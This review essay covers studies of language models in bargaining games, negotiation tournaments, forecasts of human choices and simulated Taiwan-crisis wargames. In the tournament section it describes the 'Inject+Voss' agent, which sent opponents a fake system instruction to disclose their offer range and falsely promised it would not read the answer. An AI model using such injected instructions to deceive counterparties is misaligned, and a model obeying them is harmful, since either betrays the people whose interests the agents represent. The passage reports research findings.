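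*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) tested six models, including two reasoning models (o3-mini and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1), in 2,700 simulated games. It assigned players greedy, fair or selfless beliefs and compared their behaviour with ranges estimated from earlier human studies. This design tests how well a model plays an assigned role, and a model that plays a greedy character well may make generous offers when it has no assigned role.

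A small change in the rules can show whether a model is reasoning or remembering. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) let the second player in the ultimatum game answer the opening offer with a counter-offer, which the first player then had to accept or refuse. By backward induction, the first player will accept any positive counter-offer, so the second player should turn down an ordinary opening offer and demand nearly everything.

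GPT-4 had learned the rational moves for the ultimatum game but did not fully apply them to the three-turn game. It sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game in its written reasoning. Its choices also changed with the amount of money at stake, although the equilibrium strategy doesn't. People do this too, and rarely refuse a low share of a very large sum. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might well solve the three-turn game.

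### Alternating offers

Most negotiators can answer an offer with one of their own. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed a well-known formal model of this, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum until one of them accepts. Each player has a discount factor between 0 and 1, which is the value today of receiving one unit a round later. A player with a factor of 0.9 loses 10% of a share's value by waiting a round, and a more patient player has a higher factor.

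Call the discount factors d₁ and d₂. Let x be the share that player 1 gets when player 1 proposes, and y the share that player 2 gets when player 2 proposes. Player 1 has to offer player 2 just enough to make waiting pointless, so

1 − x = d₂y

By the same reasoning, player 2 has to offer player 1 enough when their positions are reversed, so 1 − y = d₁x. Combining the two equations gives the share of whoever moves first:

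x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

Suppose player 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and player 2 has a discount factor of 0.8. Player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or 71.4% of the money, and player 2 gets 28.6%. If player 2 refused and made the next proposal, they would get 35.7%, but a round's delay would reduce that to 0.8 × 35.7 = 28.6% in present value. Player 2 gains nothing by waiting, so they accept immediately.

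In alternating-offers bargaining, if both players have a discount factor of 0.9, player 1 gets only 52.6% in equilibrium. *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out that the advantage of moving first disappears as equally patient players become more patient. A nearly equal offer may therefore be the equilibrium in this game, though it is far from equilibrium in the ultimatum game, so a researcher can't judge how literally a model applies game theory from the generosity of its offers alone.

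The formula is very sensitive to the other player's discount factor, which negotiators seldom know. If player 1 believes that player 2's factor is 0.8 when it is really 0.9, player 1 offers 28.6%. Player 2 can do better by refusing, because the share they could get next round is worth 47.4% to them now. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies bargaining in supply chains, treats shares like these as only building blocks for a prediction when one side has private information.

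Real bargaining partly matches the theory. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid lower prices, which is consistent with Rubinstein's model. But sellers gradually lowered their offers and buyers raised theirs, whereas players in the model agree on the first proposal. Experienced eBay users also got better deals. They could have learned to do so from practice, without knowing any theory.

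### A competition entry that used the formula

*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes a competition entry, an agent that played bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion games against a pool of people and AI agents. Conventional software calculated the agent's moves, using Rubinstein's formula for open-ended bargaining, and a language model wrote the accompanying messages. The results are therefore evidence about how well following game theory literally works, but not about whether language models are inclined to do so.

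Arnold spent most of the development time on strategies that were optimal in theory but did poorly against live opponents. One problem was that discount factors close to 1 could make the agent demand the whole sum or ask for nothing, because in Rubinstein's formula a player who loses nothing by waiting gets everything if the opponent loses even a little. Arnold limited the agent's share to between 30% and 70%.

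The agent also read too much into single offers. It estimated an opponent's patience from the share the opponent asked for, and one erratic demand raised its estimate of the opponent's discount factor from 0.819 to 0.92. If the agent's own factor had been 0.9, this would have cut the share it proposed for itself from 69% to 47%. Arnold made the agent update its estimate more cautiously. In simulations, though, replacing the opponent estimates with fixed assumptions only lowered the average bargaining score from 0.238 to 0.234.

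The agent finished 55th out of 198 teams. Its best rating in the bargaining games was 1,996, just below the competition's median of 2,000. It did better in price negotiations, with a best rating of 2,131, where it used a schedule for making concessions as the deadline approached instead of an equilibrium formula. The games are too different for the ratings to show which method is better, but the bargaining result suggests that even a carefully corrected version of the formula gave the agent no clear advantage over other teams.

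The persuasion games show how much players can lose by ignoring reputation. A seller knows whether each product is good or bad and advises the buyer whether to buy it. Suppose half the products are good, a good one is worth 30 to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is 20. In the theoretical solution, the seller recommends every good product and half of the bad ones. Two thirds of the recommended products are then good, so a recommended product is worth 20 on average and the buyer is just willing to buy it.

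That solution assumes a buyer who treats every round separately. Many live buyers remembered earlier rounds, and discovering a single bluff could make them buy less for the rest of the game, so the agent could lose more than the bluff had earned. Arnold limited bluffing in the first three rounds and stopped it after three refusals in a row. The agent's original mistake was to apply a one-round solution to a repeated relationship. Formal models of reputation would have predicted this problem, as the chain store example showed.

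### Warmth and dominance in a large tournament

Most negotiators also talk, and a large tournament tested whether friendly or forceful language works better. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators, which held 180,098 negotiations with each other. In the preliminary round they haggled over a used table. In the final they negotiated a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair. Each contract covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on the ones that mattered less to them.

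All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The organisers told each one to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow only the entrant's advice. The tournament therefore compared strategies written by people and reveals little about how a model bargains by default.

Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness). Warmer agents earned more on average because they reached more deals. In contract negotiations that ended in a deal, however, they earned slightly less than colder agents.

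The rental negotiations show why reaching a deal mattered so much. An agent that failed to agree got 500 points, while an average deal must have been worth around 2,700, since the average across all rental negotiations was about 1,900 and 63% ended in agreement. Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates imply that an agent that scored 50 points higher on warmth earned about 90 fewer points per deal but about 226 more overall. The ultimatum game has the same trade-off, because a player who demands a little more from each deal can easily lose more through refusals.

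Warmth and dominance together explained only about 1% of the variation in rental points between individual negotiations, and even less of the variation in agents' earnings in the other exercises. But each agent negotiated hundreds of times, so small effects could add up. A difference of 226 points is slightly more than the typical spread between agents' average scores in the rental negotiations, enough to change an agent's ranking.

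Dominance had a less consistent effect. Agents that scored 50 points higher on dominance got prices about $3 better for the chair, where the average gain was about $28. Dominance brought no such benefit in the table negotiations and had no clear effect on overall earnings from the contracts.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents from the tournament. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to earn much. "Therapist 2.0" did well with instructions that combined friendliness with hard bargaining: build rapport, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible.

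After seeing their preliminary results, the 157 people who entered agents in both rounds moved in the opposite direction, writing instructions that were less warm and more dominant on average. Competitive pressure may have led them to put more weight on winning each deal than on reaching one. If people make this mistake when instructing a model, their instructions may contribute as much to its hard bargaining as its training does.

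The evidence that warmth helps is only correlational, because entrants wrote their own instructions and the warmer ones may have differed in other ways. All the opponents were copies of one model, which may respond to politeness differently than people do. Arnold's results are another reason for caution. In the persuasion games, buyers accepted 50% of sales pitches that appealed mainly to care and 68% of those that appealed to loyalty. In price negotiations, the type of appeal made no clear difference. These results are also correlational, but they suggest that kind words matter less once there is a price to accept or refuse.

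In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports a warning from Jared Curhan, one of the tournament's researchers, that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are too poor for it to walk away.

### Calculation and private information

Vaccaro and colleagues did not score agents on formal calculation, so the tournament can't show directly whether such calculation helped. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared methodically. According to MIT Sloan, its instructions had it analyse its role and goals, judge the importance of each issue and decide in advance when to walk away. The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations prepared similarly, according to Vaccaro and colleagues, and also assessed what the other side might want. Its opponents gave it the second-highest satisfaction rating in the competition.

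The agent calculated carefully, much as negotiation courses teach people to do, but it did not work out an equilibrium and assume that the opponent would follow it. Nobody can say how much the preparation contributed, because there was only one agent and its instructions also told it to hide its reasoning from opponents.

Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, tricked its opponents into revealing private information. It sent them what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening position to their final one, and assured them that it would not see the answer. It then used the answer to press for better terms. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction. A person would probably recognise the trick, so success against other models is weak evidence of skill at bargaining with people.

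The tournament had no comparison with professional negotiators. About 31% of entrants reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience, but they wrote instructions and did not bargain themselves. Kitadai and colleagues used human data from classrooms, and Arnold does not separate results against people from results against AI agents. These studies therefore can't show whether a model bargains more literally than a professional would.

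### Bargaining on someone's behalf

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate large numbers of supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan. A company might want its agent to maximise profit, but ordinary clients may expect it to respect the same norms as a person. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people judged an equal split the most appropriate way to divide money, whether a person or a model divided it. They were only slightly more tolerant of refusing 4 or more units out of 10 when a model was involved. An agent that offered 1 out of 100 could lose the deal and embarrass its client.

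Agents can also fail in much simpler ways. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes research in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have with an agent as capable as the seller's. In one case, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900. An agent that applied bargaining theory literally would have treated the most its client was willing to pay as a limit and rejected the deal.

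## How well models predict what people will do

An adviser who reasons soundly can still give bad advice if their forecast is wrong. Suppose a government is considering a tariff worth 10 if its trading partner does nothing and −20 if the partner retaliates. Retaliation would also hurt the partner, so an adviser who assumes perfect rationality and no later disputes predicts no retaliation and recommends the tariff. If governments in this position retaliate 60% of the time, the tariff loses 8 on average.

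In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 predicted its opponent's moves correctly but didn't use the predictions. In the repeated games in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model's moves mostly did follow its beliefs about the opponent, so wrong beliefs led to worse play. The model misidentified tit-for-tat in almost half of the rounds they played. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, although tit-for-tat would have cooperated again as soon as the model did.

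### Forecasting choices between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of whether models expect people to be too rational. It used 9,831 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The researchers counted the second option as the rational choice because it has the higher expected value, $6. This standard is narrow, since a person who dislikes risk can have good reasons to take the $5.

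The researchers asked five models to predict a participant's choice, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table gives the results for two of the models.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate answer | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.28 | 0.48 |
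| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the highest expected value. When the models reasoned first, they in effect calculated the expected values and predicted that people would do the same. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities when it answered immediately.

When the models reasoned step by step, they ranked the problems slightly better, but their forecasts became overconfident. They gave the same answer every time, so the forecast for a gamble that 60% of people chose was either 100% or 0%. As a result, GPT-4 Turbo's average squared error rose from 0.137 to 0.160. Asking the models for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble only slightly reduced their bias towards expected value. GPT-4o's forecasts of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its forecasts for people were.

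People make a similar assumption about each other. In a second experiment, the models saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Someone who gives up three other sweets to get that one presumably likes it more than someone who gives up only one. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking from an earlier study, which almost exactly matched a ranking based on the assumption that choosers are rational.

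Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' choices between the gambles, so their results can't show that a model would predict worse than a human adviser. They cite a 2006 study in which people expected others to be less affected by risk than those others actually were. Because the gambles had no opponent, they test whether models expect people to calculate, but not whether models expect people to reason about each other. Liu and colleagues first released the work in June 2024, so the models they tested are old.

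### Base models and post-trained models

The largest test of forecasts in strategic games found that post-training usually makes a language model worse at predicting people who play each other repeatedly. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Commercial chatbots use post-trained models. The test, reported in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds.

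The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, followed by an unfinished line where the decision came next. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. If a model gave 60% to "accept", 30% to "reject" and 10% to everything else, its forecast was 60/(60 + 30), or a 67% chance of acceptance. The better model in each pair was the one whose forecasts had the higher correlation with people's decisions.

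| What people were deciding | Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept a division of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Whether to buy from a seller who may be bluffing | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Whether to accept a price | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Moves in repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

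Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons counted, out of a possible 480 (120 pairs of models across four kinds of game). The researchers excluded a comparison if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the available decisions, or if neither model's forecasts reached a correlation of 0.3. With no exclusions, base models won 380 of the 480, so their advantage remains but shrinks from nearly ten to one to about four to one.

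The wording of the prompts doesn't explain why base models predicted people's decisions better than post-trained models. Base models won about five times as often whether both kinds of model received plain text or the chat format that only the post-trained models had learned. In a separate check on bargaining and price negotiation, base models won 105 comparisons to 3 when the prompt explicitly asked what a participant had decided, and 101 to 5 when it gave the model the role of a researcher in behavioural economics. Asking a post-trained model for a realistic forecast therefore may not fix the problem.

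Base models were still not good forecasters. Their predictions in bargaining often had a correlation of around 0.4 with people's decisions, and no base or post-trained model reached 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or price negotiation. Perfect scores were impossible, because nobody can tell which 30% of people will refuse an offer that 70% accept. But some post-trained models did worse than guessing. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39, while the post-trained version had a correlation of −0.27, meaning people were less likely to accept the offers it rated as more acceptable.

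### Where post-trained models did better

Post-trained models were better than base models at predicting people who had no history with their opponent. Shapira and colleagues also tested the models on 2,416 one-round games with two players and two options each. Post-trained models won 57 comparisons to base models' 14 and led in all 12 types of game. They also won 62 to 28 on a set of gambles.

The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Their first-round leads in price negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23) could easily be chance. After the first round, players can retaliate, return favours or stop trusting someone, and post-trained models predicted these reactions less well.

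In the one-round games, the post-trained models' forecasts were closer to Nash equilibrium, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28 for base models. This is the most direct evidence here that post-training strengthens the assumption that opponents are rational. The shift toward equilibrium made the forecasts more accurate because people's choices in these games were also fairly close to equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.62. The forecasts may also have improved because textbooks discuss simple one-round games so often that post-training reinforces familiar answers.

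### Approved behaviour and equilibrium

Shapira and colleagues call the post-trained models' bias "normative", meaning that the models predict what people endorse instead of what they do. Endorsed behaviour includes fairness and cooperation, so it can be very different from equilibrium play. For example, many people would approve of cooperating in a one-round prisoner's dilemma and splitting the money equally in the ultimatum game, but equilibrium play involves neither.

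The researchers explain the bias with a formula for what a common kind of post-training would produce if it worked perfectly. Let p be the base model's probability of a response, R the score that the response gets for human approval, and β a setting that limits how far training can move the model. The new probability is proportional to

p × exp(R/β)

Suppose a base model predicts that a player whose partner has defected will retaliate with 30% probability and forgive with 70%. If forgiving scores 2β higher than retaliating, training multiplies the odds of forgiveness by e², or about 7.4, which lowers the predicted chance of retaliation to about 5%. An adviser using the 5% forecast would badly underestimate the danger of provoking someone. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment compared finished models and did not test the mechanism.

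The bias may therefore lead a model to expect too much kindness, too much calculation or both, depending on the game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports an example of too much kindness. In a public goods game, players decide how much of their own money to put into a pot that benefits everyone, and a selfish player usually contributes nothing. People's contributions fell over time, while those of models of every size stayed level or rose. Anyone using those models to forecast people's contributions would have expected too much cooperation, which is the opposite of assuming that players are selfish and rational.

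Shapira and colleagues measured closeness to equilibrium only in the one-round games. Their results from the longer games are strong evidence that post-trained models are worse at predicting what people do, but they don't show that the models predicted equilibrium play.

The results may not carry over to diplomats or officers either, because the researchers did not select any of the players for strategic experience. In the longer games, everyone played against a language model or moves that GPT-4 had generated in advance. Most were not told this, and the players in the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes knew only that their opponent might be artificial. People respond to how they are treated, so they may have reacted differently to these opponents than they would to other people.

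The pairs also included only models that anyone can download, with at most 72 billion parameters, because the leading companies do not release base versions of their best models. The method recorded each model's forecast before it could reason. The gamble experiment suggests that reasoning could change the forecasts a good deal, but not necessarily improve them.

### Forecasts by newer models

Newer models still make large errors when they predict what individual people will do. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on records from an online platform for economic games, with players from more than 50 countries. In one task, a model saw a person's earlier moves in a game and predicted the next one. With all choices converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the best model, Claude Opus 5, was off by 17.7 points on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 5 predicted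 the wrong move 23% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, 35% of the time.

In the number-guessing game, the models were more accurate when given a person's earlier guesses. When they tried to reproduce people's opening guesses from the rules alone, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra both missed by exactly 35.5 points on average. They would miss by that much if they answered 0 every time and people's guesses averaged 35.5, close to the 36.7 average of Nagel's students. Claude Opus 5 missed by 19. When the models predicted a person's next guess from earlier ones, all three were off by about 11. A model may start from the equilibrium and still adjust its predictions to evidence about a particular person.

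Models that knew more economics did not reliably make better forecasts. GPT-5.4 answered 96% of questions from an economics olympiad correctly, compared with 78% for the older GPT-4.1. Yet GPT-4.1 was better at predicting people's next moves, with an average error of 18.1 points compared with 21.1 for GPT-5.4. It also won 17% of its number-guessing sessions against recorded human players, about the rate expected of an average player in a group of six, while GPT-5.4 won 8%. Claude Opus 5 did well on both the olympiad and the forecasts, so knowing the theory doesn't prevent good prediction.

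Models also underestimate how much people differ. In the experiment, the standard deviation of the leading general-purpose models' answers was only 53 to 70% of that of human answers. Such forecasts are most dangerous when the right decision depends on unusual opponents, as in the standoff where a 10% chance of facing a determined rival was enough to make standing firm a mistake.

Huang and colleagues found that models forecast people's choices much better when asked once how a whole population would choose than when asked repeatedly for a single first move. The average gap between the forecast and human distributions fell from 21.3 points to 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 24.9 to 6.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These models can evidently estimate fairly well how much people's choices vary, but they make little use of this information when answering as one person. An analyst who wants to know how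 a rival might respond would therefore do better to ask for the range of likely responses and their probabilities. This method has worked for large populations, but it may work less well for one foreign leader, about whom there is no comparable record. The simulated nuclear crises in a later section test forecasts about a single rival, though that rival is another model.

### When the prompt describes the opponent

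Models can adjust their forecasts when they learn who the opponents are, but they don't reliably adjust by the right amount. In the number-guessing experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues, the right response to a conference audience replacing the students was to lower the guess by about 7. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o came close, lowering their guesses by 5 or 6. Gemini and Llama lowered theirs by too much, and GPT-4o mini lowered its guess by only 2.

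Other labels had even larger effects. When the target was two thirds of the average, GPT-4o guessed 8.6 against people who scored high on a test of reflective thinking and 30.4 against those who scored low. All five models guessed lower against the high scorers, as the human players had. They also guessed higher against angry opponents than against calm ones, which matched the original finding that anger makes people reason less well.

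The original experiment found no clear effect of sadness on people's guesses, but four of the five models guessed higher against sad opponents than against neutral ones. Gemini's average guess rose from almost 0 to 13.7. A model may be applying a stereotype about sad people, or experts, when it has no good evidence of how they play. The prompts also placed the model in the same group as its opponents, so some of the change may come from playing a sad person instead of predicting one.

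If an intelligence briefing calls a foreign leader "irrational" or "a seasoned negotiator", that label could change a model's forecast more than the evidence justifies. A simple check is to remove the label, keep the record of what the leader has done, and see whether the forecast changes.

### What people expect from models

People also assume that models will play rationally. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, 72 students played a three-person guessing game for a prize of £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The target was two thirds of the average guess. The students' average guess was 29 against each other and 23 against the models, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

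Eleven students guessed 0 against the models. Six of them said the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that all three players could share the prize. This is a strange reason to choose 0, because the players would share the prize if they all chose the same number, whatever it was. Half of the students guessed lower against the models than against people, but more than a third guessed higher.

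Part of the change may have come from practice, since the students always played against people first. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several other versions before the relevant game against people. In those three sessions alone, the average guesses differed by 4 points, compared with 6 across all four, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Guesses of 0 still increased by about as much, but this result was less certain because it came from fewer students.

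The students were wrong about the models, but this did not hurt their results. Both models chose 50, so if a student guessed 0, the average was 33.3 and the target was two thirds of that, or 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won. In bargaining, the same mistake could lose someone the deal. A later section covers how a model's advice changes people's own decisions.

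These expectations can also become more accurate as models change. The students played against GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in April 2024. Results from the experiment by Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 opens with 0. If it does, a student who expected equilibrium play from that model would now be right. Claude Opus 5 had a smaller error than GPT-5.4 in that game, so it can't have guessed 0 every time, and the same student could still be wrong about it.

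## A wargame played by security experts and by models

In the forecasting experiments, models tried to predict the choices of people who were mostly members of the public. Lamparth and colleagues instead ran a wargame about a crisis near Taiwan with national security experts, then had language models simulate teams of experts playing the same game. The models reproduced many of the experts' choices but differed on others, sometimes in a more aggressive direction. The game did not measure equilibrium reasoning, so the results can't establish whether such reasoning caused the differences.

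### The crisis

The game is set in 2026. Chinese coast guard ships have told an American aircraft carrier group to leave the area near the Taiwan Strait, and boats from China's maritime militia are manoeuvring dangerously close to it. When a helicopter brings security staff to an American destroyer with a mechanical fault, the militia fires at it with light weapons but hurts nobody. Players play six senior officials who advise the President, including the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the commander of US forces in the region.

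In the first move, the players recommend rules for opening fire and for using a new AI defence system. The system chooses targets and can either fire on its own or leave that decision to a person. According to the briefing, it is 25 to 30% more effective when it fires on its own. The President's priorities are, in order, protecting the lives of American service members, limiting damage to the carrier group, and avoiding escalation with China.

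In the second move, the players learn that the President let the system fire on its own, regardless of what they had recommended, and that it killed Chinese fishermen. They must then recommend a response.

The researchers randomly varied three details. The system had assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time in tests, and its crew had either basic or extensive training. China reacted to the deaths in one of two ways. In one version, it claimed the seas around Taiwan as internal waters and moved to control the island's airspace. In the other, it condemned the shooting and announced military exercises, but called for calm and withdrew its boats from around the carrier group.

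Players could select any of 21 actions. The first move offered seven orders, ranging from firing on nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs. The second offered fourteen responses, including diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations and a military attack.

### Why the number of experts differs

The study has two versions. The conference version, which Lamparth and colleagues published in October 2024, covers half as many experts as the fuller version and one fewer model.

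| | Conference version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 107 | 214 |
| Teams | 21 | 48 |
| Actions on which GPT-3.5 matched the experts | 13 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Actions on which GPT-4 matched the experts | 8 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Actions on which GPT-4o matched the experts | not tested | 9 of 21 |

The experts had backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the armed forces or government, so some of them may never have taken part in a real crisis decision.

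A match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often human and simulated teams chose an action. If half the teams choose an action, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for 48 teams and about 21 points for 21 teams. A model could therefore be off by 10 points and still match. The larger sample should have made real differences easier to detect, yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both matched on more actions than in the conference version. Some of the earlier differences may have come from the particular 21 teams in that version.

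Counting matches also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but its teams chose to fire on nearby Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4's, and to activate the civilian reserve or draft 52 points more often. In a real crisis, the difference in how often they chose to fire could matter more than all the matches combined.

### Simulating experts instead of deciding

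Each model simulated a team of humans playing the wargame instead of playing as itself. The prompt included an instruction to be as accurate as possible about how humans would behave, and descriptions of six players based on combinations of traits, such as age and expertise, from the survey of real participants. The model then wrote the whole team's discussion, about 1,050 words for each move, and gave the team's choices. Each model simulated ten teams under each of the eight combinations of details, for a total of 80 games.

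This limits what the study shows about a model's own reasoning. Suppose GPT-4 would itself advise the President to keep the AI system switched off, but expects officials to use it for choosing targets. Under these instructions, it should choose the targeting option. If the real experts then keep the system off, GPT-4 has predicted their choice incorrectly, but its answer doesn't show what it would have recommended.

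### Where the choices differed

In the first move, the models' teams were much more likely than the experts to choose the order "hold fire unless fired upon". They also used the AI system more for targeting. In the conference version, GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to let the system fire on its own. In the second move, the models more often increased defence production, a preparation for war, but they also more often offered economic incentives.

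Lamparth and colleagues concluded that the models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, and found no clear pattern in the second. The first conclusion depends partly on how to classify an order to hold fire unless fired upon. The researchers' measure of aggressiveness counts it as de-escalation, but the militia has already shot at a helicopter, and the order would let a commander shoot back without asking the President.

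That measure is the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. In the second move, 12 of the 14 responses count as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. A team that chose those two responses and diplomacy would get a positive aggressiveness score, though few diplomats would call its policy aggressive. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are subjective and use them only to compare players.

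*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a later study of simulated nuclear crises, overstates the wargame's result. It reports that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but Lamparth and colleagues wrote only that the models' responses "can be more aggressive".

By the same labels, expert teams that began with restraint were more likely than the simulated teams to continue with it. Human teams that were aggressive in the first move had a 94% chance of being aggressive in the second, compared with 65% for teams that began with de-escalation. The corresponding figures were 100% and 86% for GPT-4o, and 99% and 73% for GPT-4. An early choice to de-escalate was therefore more useful for predicting an expert team's next move than for predicting that of GPT-4o's simulated team.

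In the conference version, the responses of both the experts and the two models depended on how China behaved, but showed no clear effect of the crew's training. The models' responses also depended on the AI system's accuracy. The experts' responses may have too, but with 21 teams the effect was too uncertain to establish.

### Simulated discussion and personality

The simulated officials rarely argued. Each one usually spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others, and telling the model that players must discuss their differences did not help. In one of GPT-4's discussions, the Deputy Secretary of State preferred to hold fire no matter what, but immediately conceded that this might be impractical and accepted the majority's order. The researchers call this a "farcical harmony". GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, so newer models might do better.

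When the models simulated even these poor discussions first, their teams chose more aggressive actions than when the models stated a team's choices directly. Longer conversations made passive orders, such as holding fire at all costs, less common. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggressiveness, but GPT-4o tended to go beyond it. All three also selected more actions in total, which moved them further from the experts. The researchers chose the conversation length for their main comparison after seeing these results, and another length would have produced a different gap between models and experts.

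Personality, by contrast, had no statistically significant effect on any model's choices in either move. Lamparth and colleagues described every team member as a strict pacifist in one test and as an aggressive sociopath in another. The result is surprising because labels such as "angry" or "sad" changed models' answers considerably in the number-guessing experiments. The long briefing and the official roles may have outweighed the descriptions. An analyst who used these models to compare hawkish and dovish cabinets would have got much the same forecast for both.

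### What the game reveals about literal play

The game has no equilibrium because its actions have no payoffs. Backward induction doesn't apply, since the first move doesn't affect the second. A team also can't build a reputation with China by showing firmness or restraint, because the researchers assigned China's behaviour at random. A strategist who cares about reputation might still act on that concern out of habit, though the game doesn't reward it.

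The evidence about the rational-opponent assumption is almost as limited. The models' teams responded differently to a hostile China than to one that called for calm, so they took the opponent into account. But nobody had to predict China's next move, and we can't tell from the choices whether a model expected Chinese leaders to calculate, panic or bluff.

The researchers published six sample discussions, three each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which offer a little evidence about textbook strategy. The simulated officials talk about proportionate responses, human oversight and avoiding accidents. None of them proposes an irrevocable threat or works out how China would probably respond to each possible order. They sound more like cautious officials than strategists applying Schelling, though this may also reflect what the models predicted officials would say.

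The most relevant test bears on whether models treat the stated game as complete. The researchers ran the wargame with and without the President's three priorities in the models' briefing. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5's teams fired on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often and let the AI system fire on its own 14 points more often. A focus on the first priority, protecting American lives, might explain this, but starting a battle with China would put many of those lives at risk. GPT-4's teams chose to hold fire unless fired upon and to hold fire without the President's approval each 24 points less often, but they did not choose any other action more often. The priorities made no clear difference to any model in the second move.

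The study shows that a three-line list of priorities can change a model's advice about opening fire, and that the same list can affect two models' advice differently. It can't show whether the list also pushed the experts towards force, because they always had it.

### Other games with experts or newer models

No published wargame appears to have given experienced strategists and models from 2025 or 2026 the same role in the same crisis. League and Dawson were still calling for comparisons of AI and human play in September 2026 (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*). *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes games for the CIA in which people play alongside or against simulated characters, but their purpose is to study how the two can work together. Breaking Defense (2026) reports a US Air Force experiment in which the best of several AI tools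 planned tactical operations faster than military professionals and with fewer errors, but planning an operation is different from deciding whether to risk a war.

One earlier game had the opposite result to the usual account of models as aggressive. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game at George Mason University in December 2023, adapted from a Taiwan scenario by Jacquelyn Schneider, who also worked on the Lamparth study. Nine people, including a former ambassador to the African Union and a former Pentagon official responsible for East Asia, played senior American officials. GPT-4 separately played all nine roles, and university staff played China against each committee.

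The human committee was much more forceful than GPT-4. It authorised lethal force, if necessary, to reach a stranded American destroyer. When China blocked trade routes, the players recalled that the US Navy had protected tankers in the 1980s and threatened to escort merchant ships through the strait, then did so. They also ordered cyber operations against Chinese forces and massive economic sanctions. GPT-4 recommended defensive measures, talks and limited sanctions on Chinese commanders. It never told China what would happen if it went further.

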